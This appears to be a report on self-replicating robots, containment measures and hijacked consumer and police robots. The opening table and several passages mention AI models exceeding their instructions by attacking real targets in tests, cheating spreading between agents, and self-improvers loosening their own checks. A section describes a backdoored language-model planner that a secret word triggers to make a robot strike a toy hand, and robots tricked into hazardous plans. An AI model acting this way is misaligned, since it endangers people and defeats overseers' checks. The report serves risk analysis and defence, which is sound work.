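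### What researchers have shown and what remains an argument

| How a machine could depart from its purpose | What researchers have seen | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps changes that pass a flawed test | Wang's simulated kitchen robot did so | The departure would keep growing over many rounds in real robots |
| It changes its own test | A mutation damaged an internal check in one of Hintze's tiny models | A capable system would loosen its own standard |
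| Copying errors build up, and selection acts on them | Untested abilities decayed in Hintze's tiny models | The same would happen to capable models or robots |
| It learns traits from another model's output | Language models picked up a liking for cats from lists of numbers | Harmful traits would build up over generations |
| It exceeds its instructions without changing itself | Claude models attacked real targets during tests | The same would happen in ordinary work, or with robots |
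| It copies cheating from other agents | Cheating spread through Vaid's networks | The same would happen in working teams, and the habit would last |

The evidence is strongest for the departures from a machine's purpose that require it to change itself the least. A flawed test or a reckless model is enough to cause trouble, and copying spreads it to more machines. Evolution over many generations would take much longer, and people could slow it by checking copies and testing for more than one skill.

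## Could self-copying robots be stopped?

People could probably stop self-copying robots as long as the robots needed parts, power or chips that people control. Robots multiply slowly and are hard to hide, whereas copies of an AI model could spread in days. Engineers have proposed built-in limits meant to work even if nobody noticed robots copying themselves out of control, but each can fail. If a robot rewrites its own software, the safety tests it passed earlier may not apply to the new version.

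### The race between copying and removal

To stop a self-copying machine, people have to notice it, locate the copies and disable them faster than new ones appear. Suppose that the number of copies doubles in each period, and that people then remove a fraction f of them. The number N changes from one period to the next by

Nₜ₊₁ = 2(1 − f)Nₜ

If every robot makes one copy of itself in each period and people remove a fraction f of all the robots, the number of robots is multiplied by 2(1 − f) each period. It falls only if f is more than one half. If there are 1,000 robots at the start and people remove 60% in each period, about 107 remain after ten periods. If they remove 40%, there are about 6,200.

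How hard this is depends on how long the copies take to double. If they double every T days, then to shrink their number people must remove a share d each day that is large enough to make 2(1 − d)ᵀ less than 1. The six-hour and 30-day rows below are invented examples. The others use Zhou and Freeman's expectation that AI models on hijacked home devices would take days to double, and Forethought's estimate of about a year for fully automated robot factories.

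| Time to double | What is copying itself | Share people must remove each day | Copies after 30 unnoticed days, starting from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | A program that easily finds computers to run on | 94% | As many as there are suitable computers |
| 5 days | An AI model on hijacked home devices | 13% | 64 |
| 30 days | Robots that each build one robot a month | 2.3% | 2 |
| 1 year | Fully automated robot factories | 0.19% | 1 |

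People can often remove only a fixed number of machines in a given time, however many there are. Suppose that the robots double each month and a team can then dismantle 500 of them. If there are 400 robots at the start, the number falls to 300, then to 100, and then to none. If there are 600, it rises to 700, then to 900, and then to 1,300. The team can eliminate the robots only if it starts when there are fewer than 500.

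Missing a few copies also matters less with robots than with software. If a search removes 99% of the copies and then stops, the rest need between six and seven doublings to get back to the original number. That would take almost seven years for machines that double every year, but only about a month for software that doubles every five days.

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), the space engineer Alex Ellery cites an estimate that runaway copying on Earth would warm the planet by at least 4 °C within two years, which people could easily detect. People would probably notice stolen parts or unexplained electricity use much sooner. But in a factory that is supposed to make robots, people might mistake the extra robots for good business.

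### Power, parts, chips and repair

Cutting off supplies would affect even copies that nobody had located, though how soon would depend on the supply. Robots that run for an hour or two on a battery would stop the same day if they lost access to chargers. Without spare motors and bearings, they would break down over weeks or months. Without new chips, existing robots could keep working for years, but they couldn't build any more.

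Breakdowns help the people trying to stop the robots. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that a real replicator would probably wear out or suffer damage after making a limited number of copies. If a fraction b of the robots breaks down for good in each period, the number falls when

2(1 − b)(1 − f) < 1

If 30% of the robots break down in each period, people have to remove only 29% of the rest to stop the number from growing. If more than half break down, the number falls even if people do nothing. Withholding spare parts raises the breakdown rate, so it can work as well as hunting for the robots.

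These holds are weakest for supplies that everybody uses. A robot that needs a special charging dock is easy to cut off, but to cut off one that plugs into ordinary sockets, people would have to switch off their own power too. Robots could also live off a stockpile, or take working parts from broken robots, as Columbia's robots did when they swapped a dead bar for a charged one. The holds weaken further as closure rises. The owner of a profitable fleet may also be unwilling to cut the supply.

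### Sending the instructions from outside

Von Neumann's machine carries its own building plan on a tape. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle prefer a "broadcast architecture", in which a central computer sends instructions to many simple constructors. The constructors carry out each step as it arrives and never store the plan. Similarly, a living cell's nucleus keeps the DNA and sends out messenger molecules, which up to ten million ribosomes follow to build proteins.

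If people switch off the central computer, every constructor stops, including any that have gone missing. Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe" because the constructors can't do anything on their own. Columbia's budding robots are close to this design because an operator steers them, but they store some of their movements.

This design puts control in one central computer, so it helps only if people control that computer. In ENPIRE, the coding agents that improve the robots already run on workstations next to the arms. If the central computer ran an AI model that was pursuing the wrong goal, the constructors would still follow its instructions. Someone could also add a memory chip to a constructor, record the instructions and replay them. The design could also weaken gradually, because a robot that needs a constant signal stops whenever the connection drops, and customers would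 probably ask for robots that can do more on their own.

### Withholding an essential part

The designers of the lunar factory planned to import "vitamins", essential parts the factory would not make itself, to save effort. The same dependence can be a safeguard if people deliberately leave a machine unable to make one essential part. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of medicinal gut bacteria from which scientists removed the gene for making thymidine, a substance the bacteria need. They can live in the gut, where thymidine is available, but die within 72 hours outside it.

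Designers can combine the two methods. The nanotechnology company Zyvex worked on a scheme in which tiny robotic arms assemble more arms. Freitas and Merkle rate it as very safe because the parts, the power and the control signals all come from outside.

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben planned for self-copying machines on the Moon to depend on two outside supplies, known as vitamins. One is salt, which is scarce on the Moon and would have to come from Earth. Without it, the machines couldn't make the magnets for their motors, among other things. The other is a group of metals from asteroid debris, including tungsten and nickel, which a central mine near the Moon's south pole would supply. People could stop further copying by cutting off either supply.

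A vitamin must be something the machine can't find, make or replace. Ellery and Eiben say the salt method wouldn't work on Mars, and salt is easy to buy on Earth. An advanced computer chip would be a better choice on Earth, because few factories can make one. But chips are small and easy to stockpile, and a robot might work with a simpler one. Ellery and Eiben also expect traffic jams at the central supply points as the machines multiply. Operators would then have a reason to open more supply points, and people would have to shut all of them to stop the copying.

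### Limiting the number of generations

Human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions, partly because protective caps at the ends of their chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter each time. Ellery proposes a similar limit for machines. Each machine's memory would begin with a row of blank cells. Before copying itself, the machine would physically remove one cell, and its offspring would get the shortened row. A machine with no blank cells left couldn't reproduce.

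If every machine makes r copies in each generation, the population after i generations is

P = (1 + r)ⁱ

If every machine makes two copies in each generation, 13 generations produce about 1.6 million machines. One more blank cell would allow 4.8 million, so small mistakes in setting the limit have large effects.

A machine that makes two copies in each generation needs a second counter to make sure it stops at two. Ellery warns that if this counter sticks, copying could run away much as cancer does when cells escape their normal limit. Even if the counter fails only once in a million copies, the chance of at least one failure while 1.6 million machines are being built is about 80%. Once the normal machines have run out of blank cells, only a line with a broken counter would still be growing.

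Ellery therefore wants several layers of protection. He suggests storing a computer virus in each machine that would activate if the machine started a third copy. The virus would change the weights of the machine's neural networks so that they could only output their own weights. If the counter and the virus each failed independently once in a million times, both would fail once in a trillion. But Ellery would keep both in the same kind of magnetic memory, so one fault could disable both.

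A cap also doesn't prevent harm that machines cause before they reach it. It protects only against accidents, because an owner who wanted more machines could build the first one with a longer row.

### Keeping copies from changing

During 1999 and 2000, Freitas, Merkle and others helped the Foresight Institute draw up guidelines for tiny self-copying machines. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the guidelines rule out machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. They also recommend that designers program each machine to stop working on a set date, and that replicating systems keep a record that inspectors can trace.

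Another recommendation is to encrypt the building plan so that any copying error makes the whole plan unreadable and the faulty machine can't build anything. Without encryption, a wrong character might change the length of one strut, and the altered machine might still work and reproduce. Encryption would be a strong defence against accidental evolution, but it would not stop a self-reprogramming robot that had the key, because the robot could decrypt its plan, change it and encrypt it again.

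Ellery and Eiben would also prevent deliberate changes, by fixing the weights of each machine's neural networks and not letting the machines send messages to one another. But they admit that fixing the weights is difficult because no two machines come out exactly alike, so each network has to learn, by adjusting its weights somewhat to suit its own body.

They also consider letting the machines learn and evolve within limits, but doubt that people could fully control this. They argue that partial control is more dangerous than none because it gives an illusion of control. This is true if people stop watching, but it is too strong as a general claim, because a measure that only slows the copying still gives people more time to remove the machines.

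### Should the off switch come first?

Ellery wants engineers to work out these limits before they build the machines. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he says he isn't convinced that runaway copying is realistic, since machines can spread only as far as their resources allow. He mainly wants to show a worried public that engineers are thinking about the consequences.

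An off switch is also easier to add before a robot starts copying itself. If the first machine lacks one, its copies will too, and engineers would have to find and alter them all.

Freitas and Merkle go further and would make it illegal to build replicators that are not inherently safe. By their definition, an inherently safe machine can't survive mutations or evolve, and doesn't compete with living things for resources. They would still allow self-copying machines, which Ellery thinks are too useful for people to give up, but they suggest keeping the replicators inside a factory and sending out only products that can't copy themselves. This would probably give people on Earth most of the benefits. It is less useful on the Moon, where the point of self-copying machines is to build an industry with no factory or workers to start from.

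Freitas and Merkle are also optimistic because people have lived with self-copying things for thousands of years, from crops and farm animals to yeast. Drexler, quoted in Universe Today, drew the opposite lesson from viruses and fruit flies, which people struggle to control. Crops support the optimistic view mainly because many of them do badly without farmers, much as a self-copying robot would without a part it couldn't make.

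### Safety limits for a robot that rewrites itself

Robots that change their own software need limits that they can't change. Zhou and colleagues would put the safety requirements, the independent evaluator and the means of stopping the robot out of reach of the improver, the software that makes the changes. The improver could then develop a better collision detector, but it couldn't redefine what counts as a collision. An agent that reads logs or edits code might also come across instructions to disable a safeguard, and these must never count as permission.

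Engineers can pair a robot's learned policy with a filter and a backup controller that run while the robot works. When the policy proposes a movement, the filter checks whether the robot could still reach a safe state afterwards. If it couldn't, the filter blocks the movement or the backup controller takes over. The backup can be much simpler than the policy because it only has to make the robot safe, but it has to take over while the robot can still recover.

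An update can break this arrangement without touching it. Suppose that a mobile robot's backup controller starts braking when a person is 0.6 metres away. The distance a robot needs to stop is

v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a is how quickly it can slow down. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and slows by 4 metres per second every second stops in 0.5 metres. If a new policy moves at 3 metres per second, the robot needs more than 1.1 metres and hits the person. The old test results are still accurate, but they describe a slower robot.

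Zhou and colleagues describe less obvious ways for safety evidence to expire:

- A failure detector may depend on internal signals from the old policy, which mean something different in the new one.
- If engineers raise the detector's alarm threshold to avoid interruptions, they may hide a real decline in safety.
- The filter can conceal an unsafe policy by correcting it more and more often, so the robot's records have to show what the policy proposed as well as what the robot did.
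- Restoring an earlier policy doesn't repair a worn joint or undo a change in friction.

A 2026 study by Coursey and colleagues tested simulated robots in changing conditions. Methods that helped the robots remember their tasks did not reliably keep them safe, and stronger penalties for unsafe behaviour sometimes made them worse at their tasks.

Even small risks add up over many versions. If the chance of a harmful event with version k is at most δₖ, then the chance of at least one such event over K versions is at most

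δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

Suppose a robot installs a new version every night for 1,000 nights, and each version has a 0.1% chance of injuring someone during its one day of use. Those risks add up to 100%, so limiting each version's risk to 0.1% does not guarantee a low total risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one injury is 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, each version's risk would have to be about one in 100,000 or less.

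Testing could hardly establish such a low risk. Testers would need about 300,000 robot-days without an injury to be 95% confident of it, and the version they tested would be out of date by the next night. Engineers therefore have to reuse evidence from earlier versions. Zhou and colleagues would allow this only while the assumptions behind that evidence still hold. They would record the physical conditions each safety claim depends on and recheck the affected claims after each update.

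Mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing. Zhou and colleagues discuss a method by Fulton and Platzer (2019) that updates a robot's model of its surroundings, its control rules and the proof of its safety together. The proof holds only if one of the models the robot is considering is accurate, and it doesn't cover arbitrary changes to the improver. Zhou and colleagues found mostly safety results for separate components, and little evidence about robots that pass on changes made to their own improvers.

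The simplest answer is to update less often. A robot updated monthly rather than daily would go through about 33 versions in 1,000 days instead of 1,000, and testers would have a month to examine each one. But this would give up much of the speed that makes self-improvement attractive.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require an outside safety assessment for six kinds of product. It will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). According to a European Parliament summary, two of the six are safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such safety systems built in. The other four are ordinary products such as vehicle lifts.

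Whether the rule applies therefore depends on what the learned software is for. If a robot arm uses a learned system to detect a person's hand and stop, the manufacturer needs an outside assessment. If the arm uses a learned policy only to insert pins, and a conventional sensor stops the arm, these two categories probably don't apply, even if the policy rewrites itself every night. The manufacturer would still have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements.

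The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act, supports this reading. Under its preamble, AI does not count as a safety function if its provider intends it only for purposes such as automation or better performance. However, the British government's explanation of the law also counts AI whose failure could endanger people, if the machine already needs an outside assessment. The government expects few machines to meet these conditions at present.

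The meaning of "self-evolving" is also unclear. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the Machinery Regulation gives no explicit technical definition, and thinks the term covers more than many engineers would assume. Manufacturers have to work out whether it includes a control policy that learns in the factory and then stays fixed, or only one that keeps learning in use.

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It moves the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation. These include risk management, the possibility of human oversight, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The European Commission has to make them apply from 2 August 2028. Monitoring after sale may matter most for robots that change themselves, because an assessment before sale covers only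 the version that the assessor saw.

None of the six categories concerns machines that copy themselves. In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2003 that called for a study of possible safety standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines. The final law called only for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which Freitas and Merkle considered a poor substitute.

Engineered microbes offer a precedent for stricter rules. According to Freitas and Merkle, worries about a genetically engineered bacterium that ate oil led the US authorities to ban such microbes outside sealed laboratories. The ban delayed the use of bacteria to clean up oil for a few years, until scientists developed improved strains without genetic engineering. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought that the Foresight guidelines might be a bit too cautious, but pointed out that rules can be relaxed with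 experience, as they were for genetic engineering. A ban on robots that copy themselves outside a factory would cause little disruption now, because nobody sells any.

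## Are attacks on existing robots the nearer danger?

Attacks on existing robots are the nearer danger. They need no new science, and the robots are already in homes, factories and police forces. In tests in 2025 and 2026, researchers remotely drove a reporter's robot lawnmower at him from Germany, made a humanoid rush at another reporter, and used one hijacked humanoid to take over a second. Robots that reprogram themselves or build other robots could still be the larger danger, because a hijacker can use only robots that already exist.

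### Fleets that one person could command

A hijacker needs to find only one security flaw in a robot whose maker has already solved the hard problems of balance and movement. Some people also have reasons to attack robots, such as money, spying or revenge, whereas a runaway robot would probably be an accident.

Origo's *Tízezernél is több fűnyírót irányíthatnak távolról a hackerek* (2026) reports that Andreas Makris, a security researcher, found he could take over any of about 11,000 Yarbo robot mowers around the world. The emergency stop button would not have protected owners, because he could restart a mower immediately. He could also read each owner's location, email address and Wi-Fi password. In a test arranged with Sean Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, in 2026, Makris steered a 90-kilogram mower at Hollister as he lay on the ground, and stopped it in time. Makris was in Germany,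 about 10,000 kilometres away.

When Makris first contacted Yarbo, the company told him that the remote access was deliberate and helped it solve customers' problems, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. After The Verge published the story, Yarbo apologised and said it had temporarily switched off remote access. SlashGear reported that the most serious flaws, in the mowers' own software, were still there.

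Robot vacuums had similar problems. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* describes how, in February 2026, the engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his DJI vacuum with a games controller and found that he could control about 6,700 in other people's homes. He reported the flaw to DJI. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a flaw that let someone with access to one Shark vacuum send commands to others. The researcher who found it tested it on two vacuums he had bought. In 24 hours he also saw about 674,000 machines on the network send the kind of reply linked to the command feature, but he did not take them over.

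These intruders could reach a whole fleet without a worm, because the robots took commands through their makers' servers. The broadcast architecture that Freitas and Merkle favour has the same drawback, since an intruder who reaches the central computer can command every machine. But central control also makes repairs quicker. SharkNinja, which makes the Shark vacuums, fixed the flaw on its servers in July 2026 without owners having to install anything.

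Factory robots have flaws too. Universal Robots, a Danish company, makes robot arms that work next to people. Its notice *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that would let an intruder on the same network run commands on the computer that controls an arm. The company released a fix. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of attacks that used the flaw when the notice was published on 11 May.

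Universal Robots says its arms are not meant to be reachable directly from the internet, so an intruder would usually have to get into the factory's network first. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, told SecurityWeek (*Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*) that this may not be difficult, because many such networks have no internal barriers. She said an attacker could at minimum take control of one arm, which might endanger people, and at worst take over a whole fleet and the equipment connected to it.

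Police and armed forces also use robots. Some police departments have the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid (Piacente, 2026, *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser*). Nottinghamshire Police in England were testing one of Unitree's robot dogs, according to ZME Science's *Cybersecurity Experts Say These Humanoid Robots Secretly Send Data to China*. Spain's cybersecurity agency has described three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a larger robot dog for armed forces and security teams. An intruder on the robot's Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras, steer it and lock out the operator. Modern Robotics reported in December that the agency knew of no fix.

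A group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference runs a database of such flaws, which opened on 2 December 2026 and had 255 entries specific to robots by mid-November. An attacker could use 167 of these flaws (65%) over a network, without a login or any mistake by the owner. The group judged that 81 (32%) could seriously affect people's physical safety. It could confirm a fix for only 127, or half, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software.

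These percentages cover only the flaws that researchers have looked for and published, so they may not be typical of all robots. Some types of robot have been studied very little. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, found only a handful of directly relevant experiments and had to rely on evidence from drones, cars and factory machines.

### One humanoid takes over another

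On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take full control of the computer that moves a G1 EDU, a version of the G1 that Unitree lists as a separate model. One worked from Bluetooth range, and Laflamme called it "wormable", meaning that a hijacked robot could pass the attack on to another nearby. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that he tested this on two robots in one room.

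His test shows that the attack can pass from one robot to another, but not that it would keep spreading, because there was no third robot for the second to infect. Nobody has tested a second generation of Columbia's budding robots either.

Unitree had fixed part of the problem before Laflamme published. The attack relied on a Unitree server that did not check who owned a robot. The company added the check in July, about two months after he reported the flaw, and this broke the exact sequence he had used. Flaws in the robot's own software take longer to fix, as Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* points out. On 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm any software version that fixed them. Modern Robotics later reported that Unitree had released a version on 1 September that is said to block the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

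Makris and another researcher, Kevin Finisterre, had disclosed a different Unitree flaw in September 2025, which affected two humanoids and two robot dogs. They warned of "a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention", according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* was more sceptical, noting that real spread would depend on how owners set up, update and use their robots. Both views are reasonable, because the flaw made a worm possible but a worm also needs enough vulnerable robots close to one another.

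A hijacked robot can also spy, or attack other computers. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, audited the G1 and found that it sent a status report to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. The reports covered its battery, joints, orientation and running services. ZME Science wrote that the robot also sent sound and video, but the audit confirmed only that it had the equipment and connections to do so.

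In another part of the audit, the researchers ran an AI hacking tool on the robot's own computer. The tool mapped weaknesses in the maker's servers and prepared an attack, which the researchers did not carry out. They wrote that the G1's security was the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. If they are right, many other robots are probably easier to hijack.

### Staged attacks and real injuries

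Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* relays a report from the Chinese news service Yicai on a demonstration at Geekcon, a security event in Shanghai. Researchers hijacked a humanoid robot with spoken commands and within minutes used it to take over a second robot that was not connected to the network. One of the robots then walked up to a mannequin and struck it.

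*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a researcher from the security company Darknavy taking control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its own controller and rushed at Yicai's reporter, swinging its fist. Another member of the team said they had needed an hour to gain control of a robot dog from a different company, Deep Robotics.

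These events show that a stranger can make a robot move violently. They are weaker evidence of how often a stranger could do it to a robot in use, because the researchers chose the robot and the place, and nobody was trying to stop them. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer quoted by Qiao, thinks some of the weaknesses exist because the industry is young. Makers ship robots with remote login and direct motor control because laboratories find these convenient, whereas car makers usually turn such functions off. These settings become more dangerous as robots move from laboratories into public places.

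No attacker is known to have caused the injuries that Qiao reports. Xu Zikai, a researcher, said that an out-of-control robot had injured a colleague's foot, and that a four-legged robot had slammed into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025. Neither account mentions hacking, and both incidents look more like malfunctions or operating mistakes than attacks.

Criminals may already be attacking robots unnoticed. Modern Robotics found no public evidence that anyone had exploited the Shark flaw, but a vacuum that secretly sent its owner's Wi-Fi password to a stranger could go on cleaning normally. Criminals have also hijacked huge numbers of ordinary home devices, including at least two million in the Kimwolf botnet. Most botnets use a device's computer and internet connection, so the first large criminal attack on robots may not involve moving them.

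### Robots that plan with language models

Some new robots use a language model to turn a spoken request into a list of steps, which lets attackers target the robot through the model's training. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) tampered with such a model and tested it on a robot arm mounted on a wheeled base. When they added a secret word to a request to serve an apple, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and brought it down on a toy hand.

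The team presented the work in 2026 at IROS, a large robotics conference. Across seven language models, with two secret words for each, the tampered planners produced the harmful steps at least 97% of the time when given a secret word and behaved normally otherwise. In a simulated home, one planner completed 68.8% of its chores before the tampering and 70.7% after, so a test that measured only chores would not have revealed the tampering.

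This attack needs more preparation than the mower takeover. The attacker has to supply the examples used to adapt the model to the robot's work, or get into the training system, and the secret word must then reach the robot. The danger is greatest for companies that buy a planner or its training data from someone they can't check.

The researchers also built a defence that uses a language model to review each step in light of the earlier ones. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* gives the example of a robot throwing away a cardboard box, which is harmless unless the robot put someone's medicine in it earlier. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, called the defence "reasonably accurate". That is good enough for an extra check, but a robot that handles knives near people needs something more reliable.

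Barez argues that robots of this kind may be dangerous even if nobody attacks them. His own tests did involve tricking the robots, which refused openly malicious commands but carried out hazardous ones that the researchers had reworded. One robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive. But he also thinks that the underlying models are poor at judging physical situations as they happen. Tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A chatbot can refuse to tell anyone how to make a bomb, but a robot couldn't use a fixed list of forbidden movements to decide when pouring is safe.

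If Barez is right, the nearest danger may be an ordinary mistake by a robot that is trying to help. His argument is plausible but untested. To test it, researchers would have to record many hours of normal use, with no one trying to fool the robot, and count the hazardous actions. They would also have to do this for people doing the same chores, because people also make dangerous mistakes, such as spilling boiling water.

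### What happened to grey goo

The dispute over runaway machines and deliberate attacks has a precedent in nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book in which Drexler warned that tiny replicators could reduce the biosphere to dust, he imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, so one replicator would become

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

The copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of raw materials long before. Drexler's more realistic fear was that someone would build replicators tough enough to live in the open, where they could crowd out bacteria and plants.

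In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another writer on nanotechnology, revised the warning in a paper called "Safe exponential manufacturing". They argued that engineers could get the benefits of tiny machines without building free-living replicators. A factory could hold the machines in fixed positions, feed them prepared chemicals and even make the parts for another factory. The machines could not move about, live off natural materials or evolve, so nobody would turn such a factory into grey goo by accident.

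Someone could still build a free-living replicator on purpose, and Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to ban this. But they thought that building one would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. Weapons made with nanotechnology would be easier to build and would attract more money. They therefore considered military competition and arms control more urgent than runaway accidents.

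This supports people who worry more about hijackers than about runaway robots. The person who made the runaway scenario famous decided that deliberate misuse was the greater problem. His reasoning also fits physical robots quite well. A company that wants more robots has little reason to build one that can live off scrap in a forest, because a factory with suppliers would be much cheaper.

The reasoning fits AI software less well. Phoenix and Drexler relied on a lack of incentive to build runaway machines, but companies already pay for agents that work alone for weeks, write their own tools and set up programs on other computers. These are some of the abilities a runaway AI would need. Coding agents that improve robots also need some freedom to change things. A machine that keeps changing itself lacks one of the properties that made the fixed factory safe, unless people firmly limit the changes.

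In the grey goo precedent, Phoenix and Drexler changed the forecast by thinking harder about what engineers would want to make, not by observing replicators. Their conclusion may be correct, but the absence of grey goo since 1986 is weak evidence for it, because nobody has built a tiny replicator that could have run away.

### A worm needs no factory

Robots that copy themselves in hardware are limited by the supply of parts. A worm doesn't need parts because it spreads to robots that already exist. If Laflamme's attack passed from one G1 to the next, the intruder would control twice as many robots without anyone building more. So attacks on existing robots could also self-replicate, though the counterargument treats self-replication as a distant danger.

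Like copies of an AI model, a worm keeps spreading only if each infected robot infects more than one other before someone repairs it. A simple estimate of that number is

R = c × v × d

Here c is the number of new robots of the right type that come within range of an infected robot each day, v is the share of them still vulnerable, and d is the number of days before the infected robot's owner cleans it.

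Suppose a company rents out humanoids for shows, and each infected robot meets two others a day. If all are vulnerable and cleaning takes three days, R is 6, and the company would have to update more than five-sixths of the robots to stop the spread. The only humanoid on a street meets no others, so R is zero however bad the flaw is. Most humanoids today are probably closer to this second case, except in laboratories, factories and showrooms. As robots become more common, c rises, and the same flaw becomes more dangerous.

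Unlike an intruder steering one mower, someone who releases a worm may be unable to stop it, especially if the infected robots no longer accept outside commands. Such an outbreak would meet three of the four conditions for the original fear, because the robots would be copying the worm, against their designers' intentions, and people might not be able to stop them. The robots would still depend on people for power, repairs and new robots.

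A worm can't infect more robots than exist, and it can normally infect only those that share a flaw. Robots that made robots could keep multiplying until they ran short of materials or energy.

### Cheaper attacks and slow repairs

Breaking into a robot used to require rare knowledge of both computers and machines. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argue that AI has removed this protection. They gave an AI tool only the names of three consumer robots (a lawnmower, a motorised frame that helps people walk, and a window cleaner), and it helped them find 38 security flaws. They estimate that it worked three to five times as fast as experts.

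The flaws gave access to 267 connected mowers. Someone nearby could send commands to the walking frame, and could probably switch off the suction that holds the window cleaner to the glass. The researchers did not carry out the most dangerous attacks, and they found two of the walking frame's twelve flaws only by reading its code.

Some of the paper's wider claims go too far. It says that finding such flaws once took months of specialised research, but an independent human team examined the walking frame in about five hours and got similar results. Many consumer robots are so poorly protected that experts also found flaws in them quickly. A person guided the AI tool throughout, the timings were not controlled measurements, and most of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool. The finding that AI saves time is still believable, because Azdoufal was also using AI when he accidentally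 came across 6,700 vacuums.

Stronger AI systems can do more without guidance. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model extra access at the start. The test did not involve robots, but many robots are connected to company networks, and Mens thinks a foothold in the network may be all an attacker needs.

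Lower attack costs make smaller targets worth attacking. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in expert time. To profit from a fleet of 267 mowers, a criminal would have to make more than $37 from each. If the attack costs $200, 75 cents from each would be enough. Many small makers have probably been safe mainly because nobody bothered to attack them.

AI also helps defenders, who can search their own products for flaws before selling them. On 2 December Anthropic showed that its Claude models could find 11 of 21 known software flaws without hints, as well as new ones that the developers could then repair. Robot makers could use such tools to remove many simple flaws. But half of the robot flaws in the new database have no confirmed fix, which suggests that flaws are harder to repair than to find. Finding more of them doesn't help owners if the maker has closed, ignores reports or can't update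 robots it has already sold.

Makers seem to respond better than they used to. When the G1's auditors contacted Unitree in 2025, the company answered at first and then stopped replying, according to Piacente. In 2026 it worked with Laflamme, paid him a reward and repaired its server before he published. DJI paid a researcher $30,000. Qiao found that Unitree had set up a security department in the second half of 2025, but Deep Robotics and EngineAI did not have one yet.

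### Nearer does not mean larger

The dangers differ in more than their timing.

| Danger | What it needs | What people have shown | Possible scale | Who is in command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider hijacks robots | One flaw and a way to reach the robots | Takeovers in tests, and access to thousands of mowers and vacuums | Every robot that shares the flaw | The intruder |
| A worm spreads between robots | A flaw, and enough vulnerable robots near one another | One humanoid taking over another in the same room | Every vulnerable robot that infected ones can reach | The intruder at first, then possibly nobody |
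| A robot's language model misjudges a situation | An ordinary mistake and no independent safeguard | Hazardous actions after researchers tricked the robots | One robot at a time, though other copies may make the same mistake | The owner, who did not intend the harm |
| An AI model copies itself across devices | A small model that can do every step | Working copies on poorly protected test machines | Possibly millions of devices, each with little computing power | Whoever released it, or nobody |
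| A robot reprograms itself away from its purpose | A flawed evaluator and no outside check | Small cases in simulation | One robot, or a fleet that shares updates | Nobody, if no one notices |
| Robots build more robots without people | Nearly complete closure, and AI that can run the whole supply chain | Single copies from ready-made parts | Limited only by materials, energy and people's response | The owner, an AI system or nobody |

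People who call attacks the nearer danger often conclude that they deserve more attention. That doesn't follow from timing alone. A common way to compare risks is to multiply the chance of an event in a year, p, by the harm it would do, H:

expected harm = p × H

Suppose that attacks on robots kill 20 people a year, and that self-copying machines have a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion people. The expected harm from the machines is then 1,000 deaths a year, fifty times as much as from the attacks. If the chance is one in a hundred million, the expected harm from the machines is 10 deaths a year, half as much as from the attacks. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so the answer depends on which number you choose.

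The uncertainty also weakens the case for ignoring the distant danger. Self-sufficient AI need not be hostile, but anyone who took Cotra's or Lee's forecast of it seriously would need a further argument to treat a runaway as a one-in-a-hundred-million event. People will probably learn from early attacks and improve their defences, but they may have only one chance to stop machines that can grow faster than people can respond.

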